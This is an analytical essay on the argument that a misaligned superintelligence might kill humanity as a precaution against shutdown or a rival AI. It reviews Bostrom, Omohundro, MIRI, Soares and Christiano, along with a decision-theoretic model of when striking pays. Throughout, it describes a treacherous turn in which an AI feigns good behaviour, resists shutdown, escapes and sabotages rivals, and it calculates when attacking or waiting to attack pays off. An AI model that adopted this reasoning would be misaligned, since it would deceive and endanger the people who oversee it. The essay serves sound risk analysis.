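# Why a superintelligence might kill humanity as a precaution

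## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Some researchers who study the dangers of AI expect that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. One of their reasons is precaution, since people left alive could one day get in its way. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, persuasion and strategy. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. Killing as a precaution means killing people to remove a possible threat, rather than for their resources, by accident or from hatred.

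No AI is a superintelligence yet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and their performance on open-ended ones.

The argument about precaution has six premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI has lasting goals. It steers towards some outcome over a long time and changes its plans when something blocks them. Tests of present AI models facing shutdown or conflict bear on this, though the models are far weaker than the AI in the argument.
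2. Those goals conflict with what people want. The same tests are relevant here.
3. People could shut the AI down, change it, or build something that competes with it. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that survivors could build a rival superintelligence, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied how people could fight back.
4. The AI foresees this. Four films in which a machine turns on people dramatise the step, though a plot is no evidence for it.
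5. The AI can remove the threat. A different RAND study examines whether an AI could kill everyone.
6. Killing is cheaper or surer than the alternatives. Denis Saklakov's mathematical model of when an AI gains by striking tests this, as does Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal to make peace pay by giving AIs legal rights. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how many people would die also turns on it.
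7. So the AI kills, and does so before people organise. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which the AI waits before it kills, bears on the timing.

The conclusion follows only if all six premises hold, and premises 3 and 5 are in tension. Premise 3 requires people to be dangerous, because an AI they could never hurt would have nothing to guard against. But premise 5 requires them to be weak, because an AI they could easily beat would lose the war it started. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that could defeat people now but is still vulnerable to something they might do later.

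### Why an AI would have lasting goals

The case for premise 1 starts with the traits an AI needs to finish long tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses the example of Stockfish, the top chess program, which always plays to win but changes its plan as soon as its opponent obstructs it. MIRI argues that any system needs both traits to finish a long project when unexpected things happen. Such a system treats a person in its way as an obstacle, much as it treats a wall. Shutdown is also an obstacle, and so is retraining, because an AI will get less of what it pursues now if people make it pursue something else.

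Much depends on how strong a sense of "goal" the argument requires. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, takes up this point. The argument works for an AI that maximises utility, meaning that it scores every possible outcome and always acts for the highest score it can get. Such an AI has a use for nearly every resource and every bit of control, which makes a large class of goals deadly. But an AI could have goals in a looser sense, as most people do, and finish a job without seeking unlimited resources or control. Companies pay for persistence, which is one of MIRI's reasons for expecting AIs to become more persistent. However, an AI could persist at a task without wanting to control everything that could ever affect the task.

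### Where the idea comes from

Steve Omohundro argued early on that an AI would defend itself even without an instinct to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published February 2008), he proposed that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. His talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess robot that values only winning. The robot will resist being switched off because it could then win no more games, and it will also copy itself to other machines and steal.

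Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the example of the same robot. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it gains a subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", and nothing in a utility function about chess counts against murder. The expectation of further attempts gives the robot a reason to kill the roboticist rather than only resist the current attempt.

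The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary that people now use. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that a few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and keeping one's present aims, help with almost any final goal, so one can predict them without knowing what the AI ultimately wants. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have an instrumental goal without one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

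The same paper supports premise 2 with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable AI might have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. This shows that misalignment is possible, but Bostrom notes that it doesn't settle how easily developers could give an AI a particular goal. MIRI goes further and thinks misalignment is very likely, because developers train an AI instead of writing its goals themselves. The AI may therefore acquire goals that at first lead to the same behavior as the intended goal but later lead to different behavior. MIRI compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food that once led them to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food.

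Bostrom concluded that an AI with a goal like calculating the digits of pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, if it could. He added in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources". Although this is the founding text for the precautionary motive, Bostrom was more confident in another motive for killing humans, which is to use them as resources.

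Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then put the pieces in order. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, the AI improves itself, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and finally acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts premise 5. Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, so that a superintelligence would stand to people as a person stands to a mouse. Davis asks what happens if the relation is more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but have not taken over.

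### Other ways an AI could kill people, or not kill them

Precaution is one of three reasons MIRI gives to expect extinction. People are potential competitors, so an AI with an easy way to eliminate all rivals would probably use it. The AI might also want the air, sunlight and food that people need, and even their bodies, because it can put matter and energy to other uses. Even an AI too powerful to see people as a threat might kill everyone as a side effect of industry. MIRI thinks self-copying machinery could spread so fast that its waste and heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

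These motives depend on different conditions. If people became harmless, the AI would lose its precautionary reason to kill them, but it could still want their resources, and its factories would still give off heat. If it moved its industry into space, the heat would no longer be a danger, but the AI might still see the people left on Earth as a threat. Somebody can therefore reject the precautionary argument and still expect extinction.

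A machine wouldn't need to be hostile to kill people as a precaution. Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and it has no feelings about them. Killing out of resentment or revenge would be a different case, and anyone who predicted it would have to explain why the machine had that motive.

Takeover means that a misaligned AI gains effectively all power from humans, whether or not it kills anyone. If an AI ruled people instead of killing them, people would have lost power, perhaps for good, but the argument would fail at premise 6 because the AI would have found an option it preferred to killing them.

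### Pre-emptive and preventive strikes

A pre-emptive strike is an attack meant to forestall one that the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields on 5 June 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In the weeks before, Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The label is open to question even in this case. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, an article in *The Middle East Journal*, finds it in law textbooks, studies of surprise attack and even travel guides, and examines what criteria could distinguish a pre-emptive war from other first strikes.

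A preventive strike aims to stop an opponent from becoming dangerous later. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had been started up. No Iraqi attack was imminent, but Israel feared that Iraq might later use the reactor to help make nuclear weapons.

An AI that killed engineers on their way to the off switch would be striking pre-emptively. The full argument is mostly about prevention, in which the AI acts before any opposition exists. This makes premise 6 harder to defend, because an AI acting on a forecast has time to try something less drastic first, while one striking pre-emptively may have only hours and can plausibly say that nothing else would have worked.

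### The treacherous turn

An AI makes what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn" when it cooperates while weak and then turns on people once it expects to win. He illustrates this in a passage from *Superintelligence* that appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his scenario, driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves very well, and lets it out.

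A weak AI with hostile aims has reason to behave well, because its makers would switch it off or retrain it if it showed those aims. If it cooperates, it survives and gains trust and access. A patient AI of this kind therefore behaves like a loyal assistant while people can still stop it, and acts openly against them only when it no longer expects anyone to be able to resist.

Bostrom warns against reading this too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination if it expected the programmers to build a successor with similar goals, and it might even malfunction in some reassuring way so that they trusted the next design more. An AI might also betray people without having planned to from the start. In another of his examples, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy is helpful for a long time because that works best. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that putting electrodes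 in the sponsor's brain would work better.

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at NUI Galway, objected that Bostrom reasons like sceptical theists, who hold that people's failure to see a good reason for some evil is no evidence that God lacks one. Similarly, if a treacherous AI would behave well, no record of good behaviour can rule one out, and for all anybody knows such an AI already exists. The objection is fair as far as behaviour goes, but researchers can also look for signs of deception inside a model, and an AI only just clever enough to think of deceiving them might be bad at hiding the thought.

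Waiting is also risky for the AI. Each extra month may make its victory more likely, but gives people time to discover what the AI is planning and other laboratories time to build a competitor. So "late" has to mean late in the growth of the AI's own strength, which could still be before anyone has begun to organise against it.

### What killing has to beat

Premise 6 is probably the hardest to establish, because an AI able to kill everyone could instead hide, leave, persuade people, deter them, bargain with them or police them.

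A superintelligence could avoid a fight with humanity by hiding or leaving. MIRI does expect a hostile superintelligence to hide, but only until it can strike decisively. If it hid for good, it would have to use few resources, and people would go on building other AIs. They would also go on building them if it left. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI which escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build a new one.

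Persuasion looks more promising. *Superintelligence 8* lists social manipulation among the powers an AI might use to escape control and win support. MIRI itself expects economies to become so entangled with AI that shutting it down grows more and more costly. People might then protect the AI for their own sake. But persuasion has to work on nearly everyone, because a single unpersuaded group with enough computers could bring the threat back.

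Deterrence has a similar gap, since an enemy who is afraid to attack today can still prepare in secret. But deterrence might be easier for an AI than for a government. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI could add a desire for retribution to its own utility function and reveal this to its opponents. They would have good reason to believe its threat to retaliate, because the AI would want to carry it out even if doing so harmed it.

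In a bargain, people would leave the AI running in exchange for their lives. The economic principle of comparative advantage gives some hope for such a bargain, since it implies that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the principle fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. For example, people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue.

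A deal that would benefit both sides may still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot trust the other to keep the deal later. People could hardly hold a superintelligence to its word after losing the power to hurt it. Bostrom mentions a possible solution, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal and lets others verify that it has done so. That might work between AIs that can inspect each other, but it is much less clear that humans could verify this in a mind far more capable than theirs.

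Policing may be the alternative to killing that is hardest for the argument to rule out. An AI that had already taken over could let people live, watch them, and keep them away from advanced computer chips. It would have to do this indefinitely, whereas killing is done once, and Soares thinks killing is easier than making everything the AI owns safe against whatever the survivors build next. But an AI able to kill eight billion people could probably watch them without much difficulty, and doing so might take only a tiny share of its resources. Whether it would choose policing depends on how dangerous a rival superintelligence would be and how likely people under guard would be to build one.

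## Nate Soares's argument that survivors could build a rival

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people could threaten a superintelligence even if they could never beat it in a war. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to hurt the first.

Soares wrote the post to explain why an AI that neither likes nor hates people would kill them. Much of the dispute that followed is about whether an AI would be completely indifferent to people, which his critics doubt.

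### The steps of the argument

Soares needs only a paragraph and a footnote for the point about rivals. Written out in full, it goes like this.

1. A superintelligence exists, and so do the people who know how to build one.
2. Unless something stops them, they can build another.
3. People alone might have no chance against the first AI, but a second superintelligence might.
4. The first AI could build everything it owns to withstand whatever people make next. It could watch people and stop every attempt. Or it could kill them.
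5. Killing them is the easiest of these.

Soares defends step 5 in the footnote. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" and argues that monitoring would have to be pervasive and catch every attempt to build a competitor while people did their best to get around it.

According to steps 1 to 3, people too weak to survive an attack could still become dangerous later, because they may build something far stronger than themselves.

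Soares's argument implies that a large army that couldn't build an AI would hardly matter to a superintelligence, but a few hundred engineers with enough chips might. The engineers wouldn't have to be hostile, because a company that built a second superintelligence to sell could threaten the first as much as a government that built one as a weapon.

Killing people to stop them from building a rival would be a preventive strike, since no rival exists yet. Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor was also preventive, but Israel bombed the reactor and did not try to wipe out the population that might build another. Soares therefore has to show why the AI would kill people instead of destroying their laboratories.

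### How dangerous a second superintelligence would be

A second superintelligence could endanger the first whatever its goals were. If it wanted what people want, it would try to take power back for them. If it had strange goals of its own, it would compete with the first AI for the same matter and energy.

Survivors who still had laboratories might also do better on a second attempt at aligning AI. According to Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity could learn to align AI by trial and error, as it has solved other scientific problems, if it could try again after failing.

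One commenter on Soares's post doubted that a second AI would matter. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building still stronger AIs, so it should worry mainly about whether its own successors will share its goals. Another commenter replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter then said that AIs built later by people would matter only if intelligence had a ceiling somewhat above the human level, high enough for a superintelligence to appear but too low for it to get far ahead of later ones.

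Suppose the first AI doubles its computing power every month, and a rival starts a year later from the same point and grows just as fast. The first AI will have 4,096 times as much computing power as the rival for as long as both keep doubling. But if growth reaches a ceiling, the rival can catch up, provided it can find enough energy and materials.

Soares says only that a second superintelligence "could in principle be a problem", and the objection does not refute this. Even a much weaker rival might do serious damage if destroying things is easier than protecting them. Still, the larger the first AI's lead, the less it gains by killing people to protect that lead.

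### A second reason, after resources

Soares treats the possibility of a rival as a secondary reason to expect extinction. He begins with resources, particularly the energy in living things. He argues that an indifferent AI would collect this energy even if it also had the Sun's, as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took.

Soares mentions the possibility of a rival only after this, when he says that the answer is "overdetermined", meaning that there is more than one sufficient reason.

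An AI that fears a rival would have to act before people finish building one, whereas an AI that only wants people's atoms could wait until it had a good use for them. Soares makes this point in a second footnote, which concerns trade. He first says that an AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, then corrects himself and says it would do so earlier, to stop people creating other AIs.

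### The 2025 book and its scenario

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents their case to a general audience. They write that people left alive might cause trouble by setting off nuclear weapons or building another superintelligence. But this is a small part of a chapter in which they mostly argue that an AI would have better uses for the world than keeping people in it.

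The book's long online supplement gives the point even less room. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* leaves the motive for wiping people out to the book. Its two central claims are that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Another page of the supplement, MIRI's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, comes closer to the rival argument. It warns against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours or "prevent any neighbors from ever coming into existence". But in a parable on the same page, the AI burns people for fuel rather than to prevent a rival.

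Soares also put resources first when he promoted the book. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he compares people to ants that die under skyscrapers because the builders don't care about them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) makes a similar comparison to orangutans, which lose their forests to people who bear them no ill will. Neither comparison involves precaution, since the people aren't acting out of fear of the animals.

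The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which Scott Alexander retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Sable's developer runs it on a very large number of chips to see whether it can solve some hard math problems. While working on them, Sable decides to escape. Copies of it get out, steal money and computing power, and recruit people to help, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend.

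At this stage Sable could kill everyone but chooses not to, because the data centres it runs in would fail without people to maintain them. It also avoids making itself much more intelligent, because it isn't sure the resulting AI would share its goals. Instead it releases a disease that causes a long medical crisis. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures, and they use AI throughout the economy to replace sick workers.

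Sable eventually works out how to improve itself without losing its goals, and becomes a superintelligence. Once it has enough robots or other machinery to manage without people, it has no reason to hide from them. It then either kills them directly or expands its industry until they die as a side effect, for example because waste heat boils the oceans. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a more hostile review, describes an ending in which tiny self-copying machines turn living matter into material for computing.

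Sable acts out of precaution mostly before the killing. It secretly sabotages other AI companies to prevent competition, and it infiltrates its own developer to make sure the company builds only stronger versions of Sable. It is even wary of its own successor. But in the end, people die because Sable no longer needs them and wants to build. If it kills them directly, fear of a rival could be one of its reasons, though Alexander doesn't mention this in his retelling.

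The story of Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is weak support for killing as a precaution. Sable worries about rivals from early on, but it deals with them by sabotage while billions of people are still alive.

### What it would cost to guard people

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied to Soares in a comment on the original post. He agreed that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, but thought the advantage would be negligible for a very powerful AI. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and still have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity.

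Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's present resources at $100 a year, which would not pay for many guards. But a superintelligence might have far more resources. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An AI that captured all of this could use a trillionth of it, or 380 trillion watts, to guard people. That is about 19 times the rate at which humanity now uses energy, and more than 47 kilowatts for each of eight billion people.

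Carl Shulman, whom Omohundro credited with the idea about retribution, joined the thread on Christiano's side. He wrote that several superintelligent "AI police per human" would use little energy compared with human bodies. The guards could also maintain the place where people lived and control its technology. The AI would not need to invent anything special for this, since it would already be using similar machines everywhere else.

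Shulman's estimate can be compared with the power used by a human body, which is about 100 watts, including about 20 for the brain. If a guard could run on as little power as a brain, five guards would use as much as the person they were guarding, and 47 kilowatts would power more than two thousand. Today's computers are far less efficient than a brain, but a superintelligence would presumably design better ones.

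Christiano's numbers also limit how much the AI could gain by killing everyone. Suppose it devotes a trillionth of its resources to guards and still faces a one-in-a-billion chance that people will somehow take everything it has. Its expected loss from that risk is a billionth of its resources, a thousand times what it devotes to guards. Killing everyone would therefore save it at most about a billionth of its resources, even if the killing took no resources and was certain to succeed.

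A completely indifferent AI would kill people for even so small a gain, so Soares's conclusion holds for the AI he set out to discuss, as long as killing people takes fewer resources than guarding against them. But Christiano argues that, with so little at stake, a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain, and a tiny dislike of people would count just as much in favor of killing them. Shulman added that an AI might keep people alive without caring about them at all, because it wanted to trade with them or study them, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react to their deaths.

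### Soares's answers

Soares replied that he was only asking what an utterly indifferent AI would do, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he would count that as killing the people it replaced.

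Soares also discussed the possibility that an AI would confine people to the solar system and keep their technology primitive forever. He agreed that if he expected this, he should not say that humanity would die, but he thought it unlikely. Shulman replied that an AI could let people live without either restriction while giving up little, and he brought up the guards in that reply. Soares did not respond to that estimate in the thread.

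In MIRI's *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want, so it spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on them. They think even this hope is probably an illusion, because the AI's other preferences would distort its preference about people. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked people might likewise want to edit people. It might also grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity would end the first time somebody wished for its destruction.

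This reply is a good reason not to expect a pleasant life under a superintelligence, but it supports the precautionary argument much less. An AI that alters people to suit its tastes isn't removing a threat, and the reply gives no reason to think that guarding people would take more resources.

### Weaker AIs and AIs at war

Christiano thought that an AI was more likely to kill people as a precaution if it was weak. Such an AI might be able to defeat people but find it hard to ensure they were harmless without killing them. It might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

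Guards would be much harder for such an AI to power. An advanced AI chip can draw about a kilowatt. If each guard ran on only one chip, a guard for each of eight billion people would require 8 trillion watts in total, more than twice the world's present electricity output. An AI that still depended on today's power stations could not supply this. It could avoid most of this power use by watching only people with the skills and equipment to build an AI, but then it might miss someone who could build one.

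But a weak AI would also need people, which is why Sable lets them live for so long. If an AI cannot run power stations or make new chips by itself, it will not survive long after killing the people who can. To live without people, it needs enough robots to do their work, and with that many robots it could probably guard people's laboratories as well. Killing everyone therefore makes sense as a precaution only in the narrow range of cases where the AI can manage without people but cannot control them. A weak AI might more plausibly kill some people and keep the rest working.

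Christiano's other case is a war between AIs. An AI that got a few days ahead of the others might end up with a much larger share of everything, even though the AIs as a group would gain almost nothing in the long run by all growing a few days faster. An AI in such a race might take what people need to live, or ruin their environment, because slowing down would put it behind its rivals. In 2023 Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

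Most of the deaths in such a war would come from haste and the need for resources. Precaution would play a part if one AI feared that people would help its enemy or build another AI to fight on the enemy's side. But killing people would not get rid of the enemy it already had. The rival argument faces this problem more generally, because the first superintelligence may have rivals from the start. Astral Codex Ten objects that Sable gets ahead only because the authors give it a new technique, whereas people with more moderate worries expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. In that case, survivors who built one more AI would add to a danger that already existed.

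Soares expected any fight over resources to be shorter than Christiano did, because he thought one AI would gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. This belief fits badly with his argument about rivals. If one AI can get so far ahead of AIs that already exist, it has less reason to fear one that survivors might build years later. A commenter on the post similarly said that the faster the first AI rose, the less it would have to fear from a later one.

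### Taking the chips instead of killing

If laboratories are the danger, the AI could destroy them and leave people alive. The same commenter suggested that it could take everyone's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He thought there was only "a very narrow range of possibilities" in which an AI would kill people solely out of fear that they would build another. A critic replied that people who had built one superintelligence would very probably build a second. The commenter answered that this would hardly matter once the first AI had seized all the available computing power.

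The commenter's argument is stronger, at least if the AI is strong. Knowing how to build a superintelligence is of little use without the computers to run it. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and they depend on equipment from a single Dutch company, ASML. If an AI destroyed those factories and took the existing chips, people would need years to replace them. They would also need large buildings and a lot of electricity, both of which are easier to detect than what someone knows.

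Another commenter proposed that the AI destroy all of humanity's technology, since eight billion people without it could not build a rival any time soon. He admitted that most of them might die anyway, because they depend on global supply chains. But the AI could destroy far less and remove only the AI chips. People fed themselves before those chips existed and could do so again. Losing every computer would be much worse, because hospitals, power grids and food deliveries now rely on computers.

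Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for preventing superintelligence requires governments to solve much the same problem a superintelligence would face in stopping survivors from building a rival. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, countries would agree to stop AI progress and inspect any large collection of GPUs. Unlicensed individuals could own only a few, perhaps fewer than ten. The treaty would also ban research into training powerful AIs with less hardware, and its members would bomb illegal data centres if nothing else worked. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this system to last for decades. If human inspectors could keep people from building a superintelligence for that long, a superintelligence that had already taken over should be able to do it for longer.

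Governments enforcing the proposed ban would have many people's support, whereas an AI enforcing its own would face people who had every reason to cheat. The proposed ban is also meant to last only until people find a safer way to build superintelligence, but the AI might want its ban to last for ever. The low limit on GPUs reflects a fear that a small amount of hardware might eventually be enough to build a superintelligence. Even after destroying the big data centres, an AI that shared this fear would have to keep looking for small hidden collections of chips for as long as people existed.

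A superintelligence with the resources in Christiano's estimate could carry out that search. A weaker AI would struggle even with the first step, because some of the most important laboratories and data centres are in countries with nuclear weapons. If it tried to take their chips openly, those countries might fight back, and the AI would have to deal with armies after all.

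## Denis Saklakov's model of when an AI gains by striking

Soares is concerned with a danger that people could create later. An AI also faces a simpler danger, which is that people switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would do better to remove this danger than to live with it. ("AGI" is short for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

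In the model, time passes in steps, which could be days or years. While humans control the AI, it collects a reward *r* in every step. The reward stands for whatever the AI is after, such as games won for Omohundro's chess robot. In every step, people may also shut the AI down, with probability *p*, after which it gets nothing.

The AI values later rewards less than earlier ones. A reward one step away counts γ (gamma) times as much as the same reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. A patient AI has a γ close to 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as one now.

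The AI can instead "confront" people, Saklakov's word for permanently ending their power to shut it down. It loses a one-off amount *C* by doing this, then collects *r* in every later step without any risk.

### What cooperating and striking are worth

Call the value of cooperating for ever *V*. The AI gets *r* now. With probability 1−*p* it is still running one step later, and its prospects are then exactly what they were before. They are worth *V* again, discounted by γ:

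V = r + γ(1−p)V

Solving for *V* gives:

V = r / (1 − γ(1−p))

If the AI strikes at once, it pays *C* and collects nothing in the first step. From the next step on it collects *r* for ever, which is worth γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on. This sum comes to γr/(1−γ), so the value of striking is:

−C + γr / (1−γ)

Saklakov's main example has *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01. With no risk of shutdown, running forever would be worth 100. The 1% risk in each step cuts this roughly in half, to 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25. Striking is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains by striking if *C* is below 48.75, which is almost 49 steps' worth of reward.

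Less patient agents would pay much less, as three of Saklakov's cases show (all with *r* = 1):

| Patience (γ) | Shutdown chance per step (p) | Value of cooperating | Value of striking before paying C | Highest C worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | none |

The agent in the last row has a 50% chance of being shut down in every step, but it would lose by striking even if *C* were zero. It cares so little about the future that everything after the present step is worth only one step's reward to it, and it would have to give up the present step's reward to secure that. Saklakov describes this agent as roughly indifferent when *C* is zero, but by striking it would lose a quarter of the value it expects if it doesn't strike.

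When striking carries no penalty, his formula for how patient an AI must be to gain by it simplifies to γ > 1/(1+√p). At a 1% risk, any γ above about 0.91 is enough. An AI with γ = 0.99 has no reason to strike if the risk is below about 1 in 9,800 per step, but an AI with γ = 0.999 would give up almost 90 steps' reward to escape a risk of 1 in 10,000. A sufficiently patient AI would therefore gain by removing the off switch, however rarely people use it.

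Nobody knows what γ a real AI would have, or whether it would discount the future in this way at all. The length of a step matters too. An AI with a 1% risk of shutdown per day would have about a 97% chance of being shut down within a year, while one with a 1% risk per year would run for a century on average.

The AI in this model collects the same *r* after a takeover as before. Winning brings it no extra resources, so its only reason to strike is precaution. If *p* were zero, cooperating would always be better than striking by *r* + *C*.

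### If the strike might fail

Saklakov assumes that a strike always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability *q*, and failure is worth nothing because people shut the AI down, then striking in the main example is worth 99*q* − *C*. At *C* = 1, the AI gains only if 99*q* − 1 is more than 50.25, so *q* has to be above about 0.52. This threshold rises to about 0.61 at *C* = 10 and about 0.91 at *C* = 40.

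These figures depend heavily on the risk of shutdown. If the probability that people shut the AI down is 5% per step instead of 1%, cooperating is worth only 16.8. At *C* = 1, the AI then gains by striking if its chance of success is above 0.18. An AI that expects people to switch it off soon gains little by cooperating, so it might strike even when it will probably fail.

### An AI whose chances improve

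Saklakov also assumes that the cost of striking is fixed. If the cost is fixed and success is certain, waiting never helps, so an AI should strike at once if it gains by striking and otherwise never strike. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if the AI became more capable over time. But Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn is about an AI that expects to become more capable.

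Suppose the AI in the main example has a 60% chance of success now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps, with *C* = 1. Striking now is worth 58.4, which is more than the 50.25 it would get by cooperating forever. If it had to choose between striking now and never striking, it would strike now.

If the AI waits, it first collects ten steps of reward, worth 9.2 after allowing for discounting and the risk of shutdown. Then it strikes. The strike is worth 88.1 when it happens but 72.1 today, because it is ten steps away and there is almost a 10% chance that people will shut the AI down first. The total is 81.2, so the AI does much better by waiting.

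If the AI's good behaviour in those ten steps persuades people to lower *p*, waiting becomes even safer. But the AI may strike before it is certain to win. Once its chance of winning has reached 90%, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if that step raises the chance by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point.

If the risk of shutdown is 5% per step, waiting ten steps is worth only 55.4, so the AI strikes now. In this example, that is better for people. The AI has a 60% chance of taking over, compared with about 81% for an AI that waits because its risk of shutdown is lower, even allowing for the chance that people shut it down first. A strong threat of shutdown may therefore provoke an earlier attack that is more likely to fail.

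### The game between people and the AI

So far people have shut the AI down at a fixed rate, whatever it might be planning. Saklakov then lets them respond, in a game where each side makes one choice. People either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He describes most of the payoffs in words:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
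| **People trust** | People: high; AI: high | People: very low; AI: value of a successful strike |
| **People pre-empt** | People: moderate; AI: zero | People: low; AI: low |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Saklakov claims that there is no stable peaceful equilibrium if the AI loses nothing by striking, meaning that striking is worth at least as much as cooperating after subtracting *C*. An AI could meet this condition when *C* is high, while the impatient agent in the first table doesn't meet it even when *C* is zero.

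The claim is correct if the AI strictly gains by striking. The AI then does better to fight when people trust it, so trust and cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. But the claim fails if striking and cooperating are worth exactly the same to the AI. Peace is then still an equilibrium, though a fragile one, because the AI gains nothing by switching to fighting, and people would lose by switching to pre-emption, since their payoff would fall from high to moderate.

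Saklakov also concludes that the two sides will end up attacking each other. For this to be an equilibrium, an AI under attack has to prefer fighting to giving up. He says it has nothing to lose because people will shut it down either way, but a failed fight still lowers its payoff by *C*. If the "low" payoff is below zero, the AI would rather give up. People would then do better to trust it, but if they did, it would do better to fight. Since no fixed pair of choices would be stable, the only equilibrium would have both sides choosing at random.

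A dangerous AI can easily close this gap. In the main example, with *C* = 1, any chance of success above 1 in 99 would make fighting better than giving up. So mutual attack is an equilibrium for almost any AI worth worrying about.

A more serious problem is that people who trust the AI still shut it down with a probability of 1% per step, because Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive fixed throughout the game. The AI in this model strikes only because people might shut it down. If trust meant never shutting it down, cooperating would be worth 100 and striking at most 99, so peace would be an equilibrium.

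People could therefore have peace by giving up the off switch, but the AI would have to believe that they had given it up. They would also lose their protection against an AI that had other reasons to attack, such as wanting resources. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights also aims to make peace worth more to the AI than fighting.

Peace is not guaranteed even when an AI would lose by striking. Saklakov compares the game to a security dilemma, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other. Peace requires people to know that the AI would lose by striking. His theorem assumes they do, but he also argues that they may be unable to check, because finding the best plan in a large, complicated problem can take an impractical amount of computation.

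### Would almost every AI want to avoid shutdown?

Saklakov assumes that the AI collects a reward for running, which gives it a reason to stay on. To show that this is typical, he relies on a theorem about power-seeking, which he says implies that for almost all possible goals a misaligned AI would do best to end human control. That claim overstates the theorem. It also conflicts with his own thresholds, since the AI in his main example would leave people alone if striking reduced its reward by 50.

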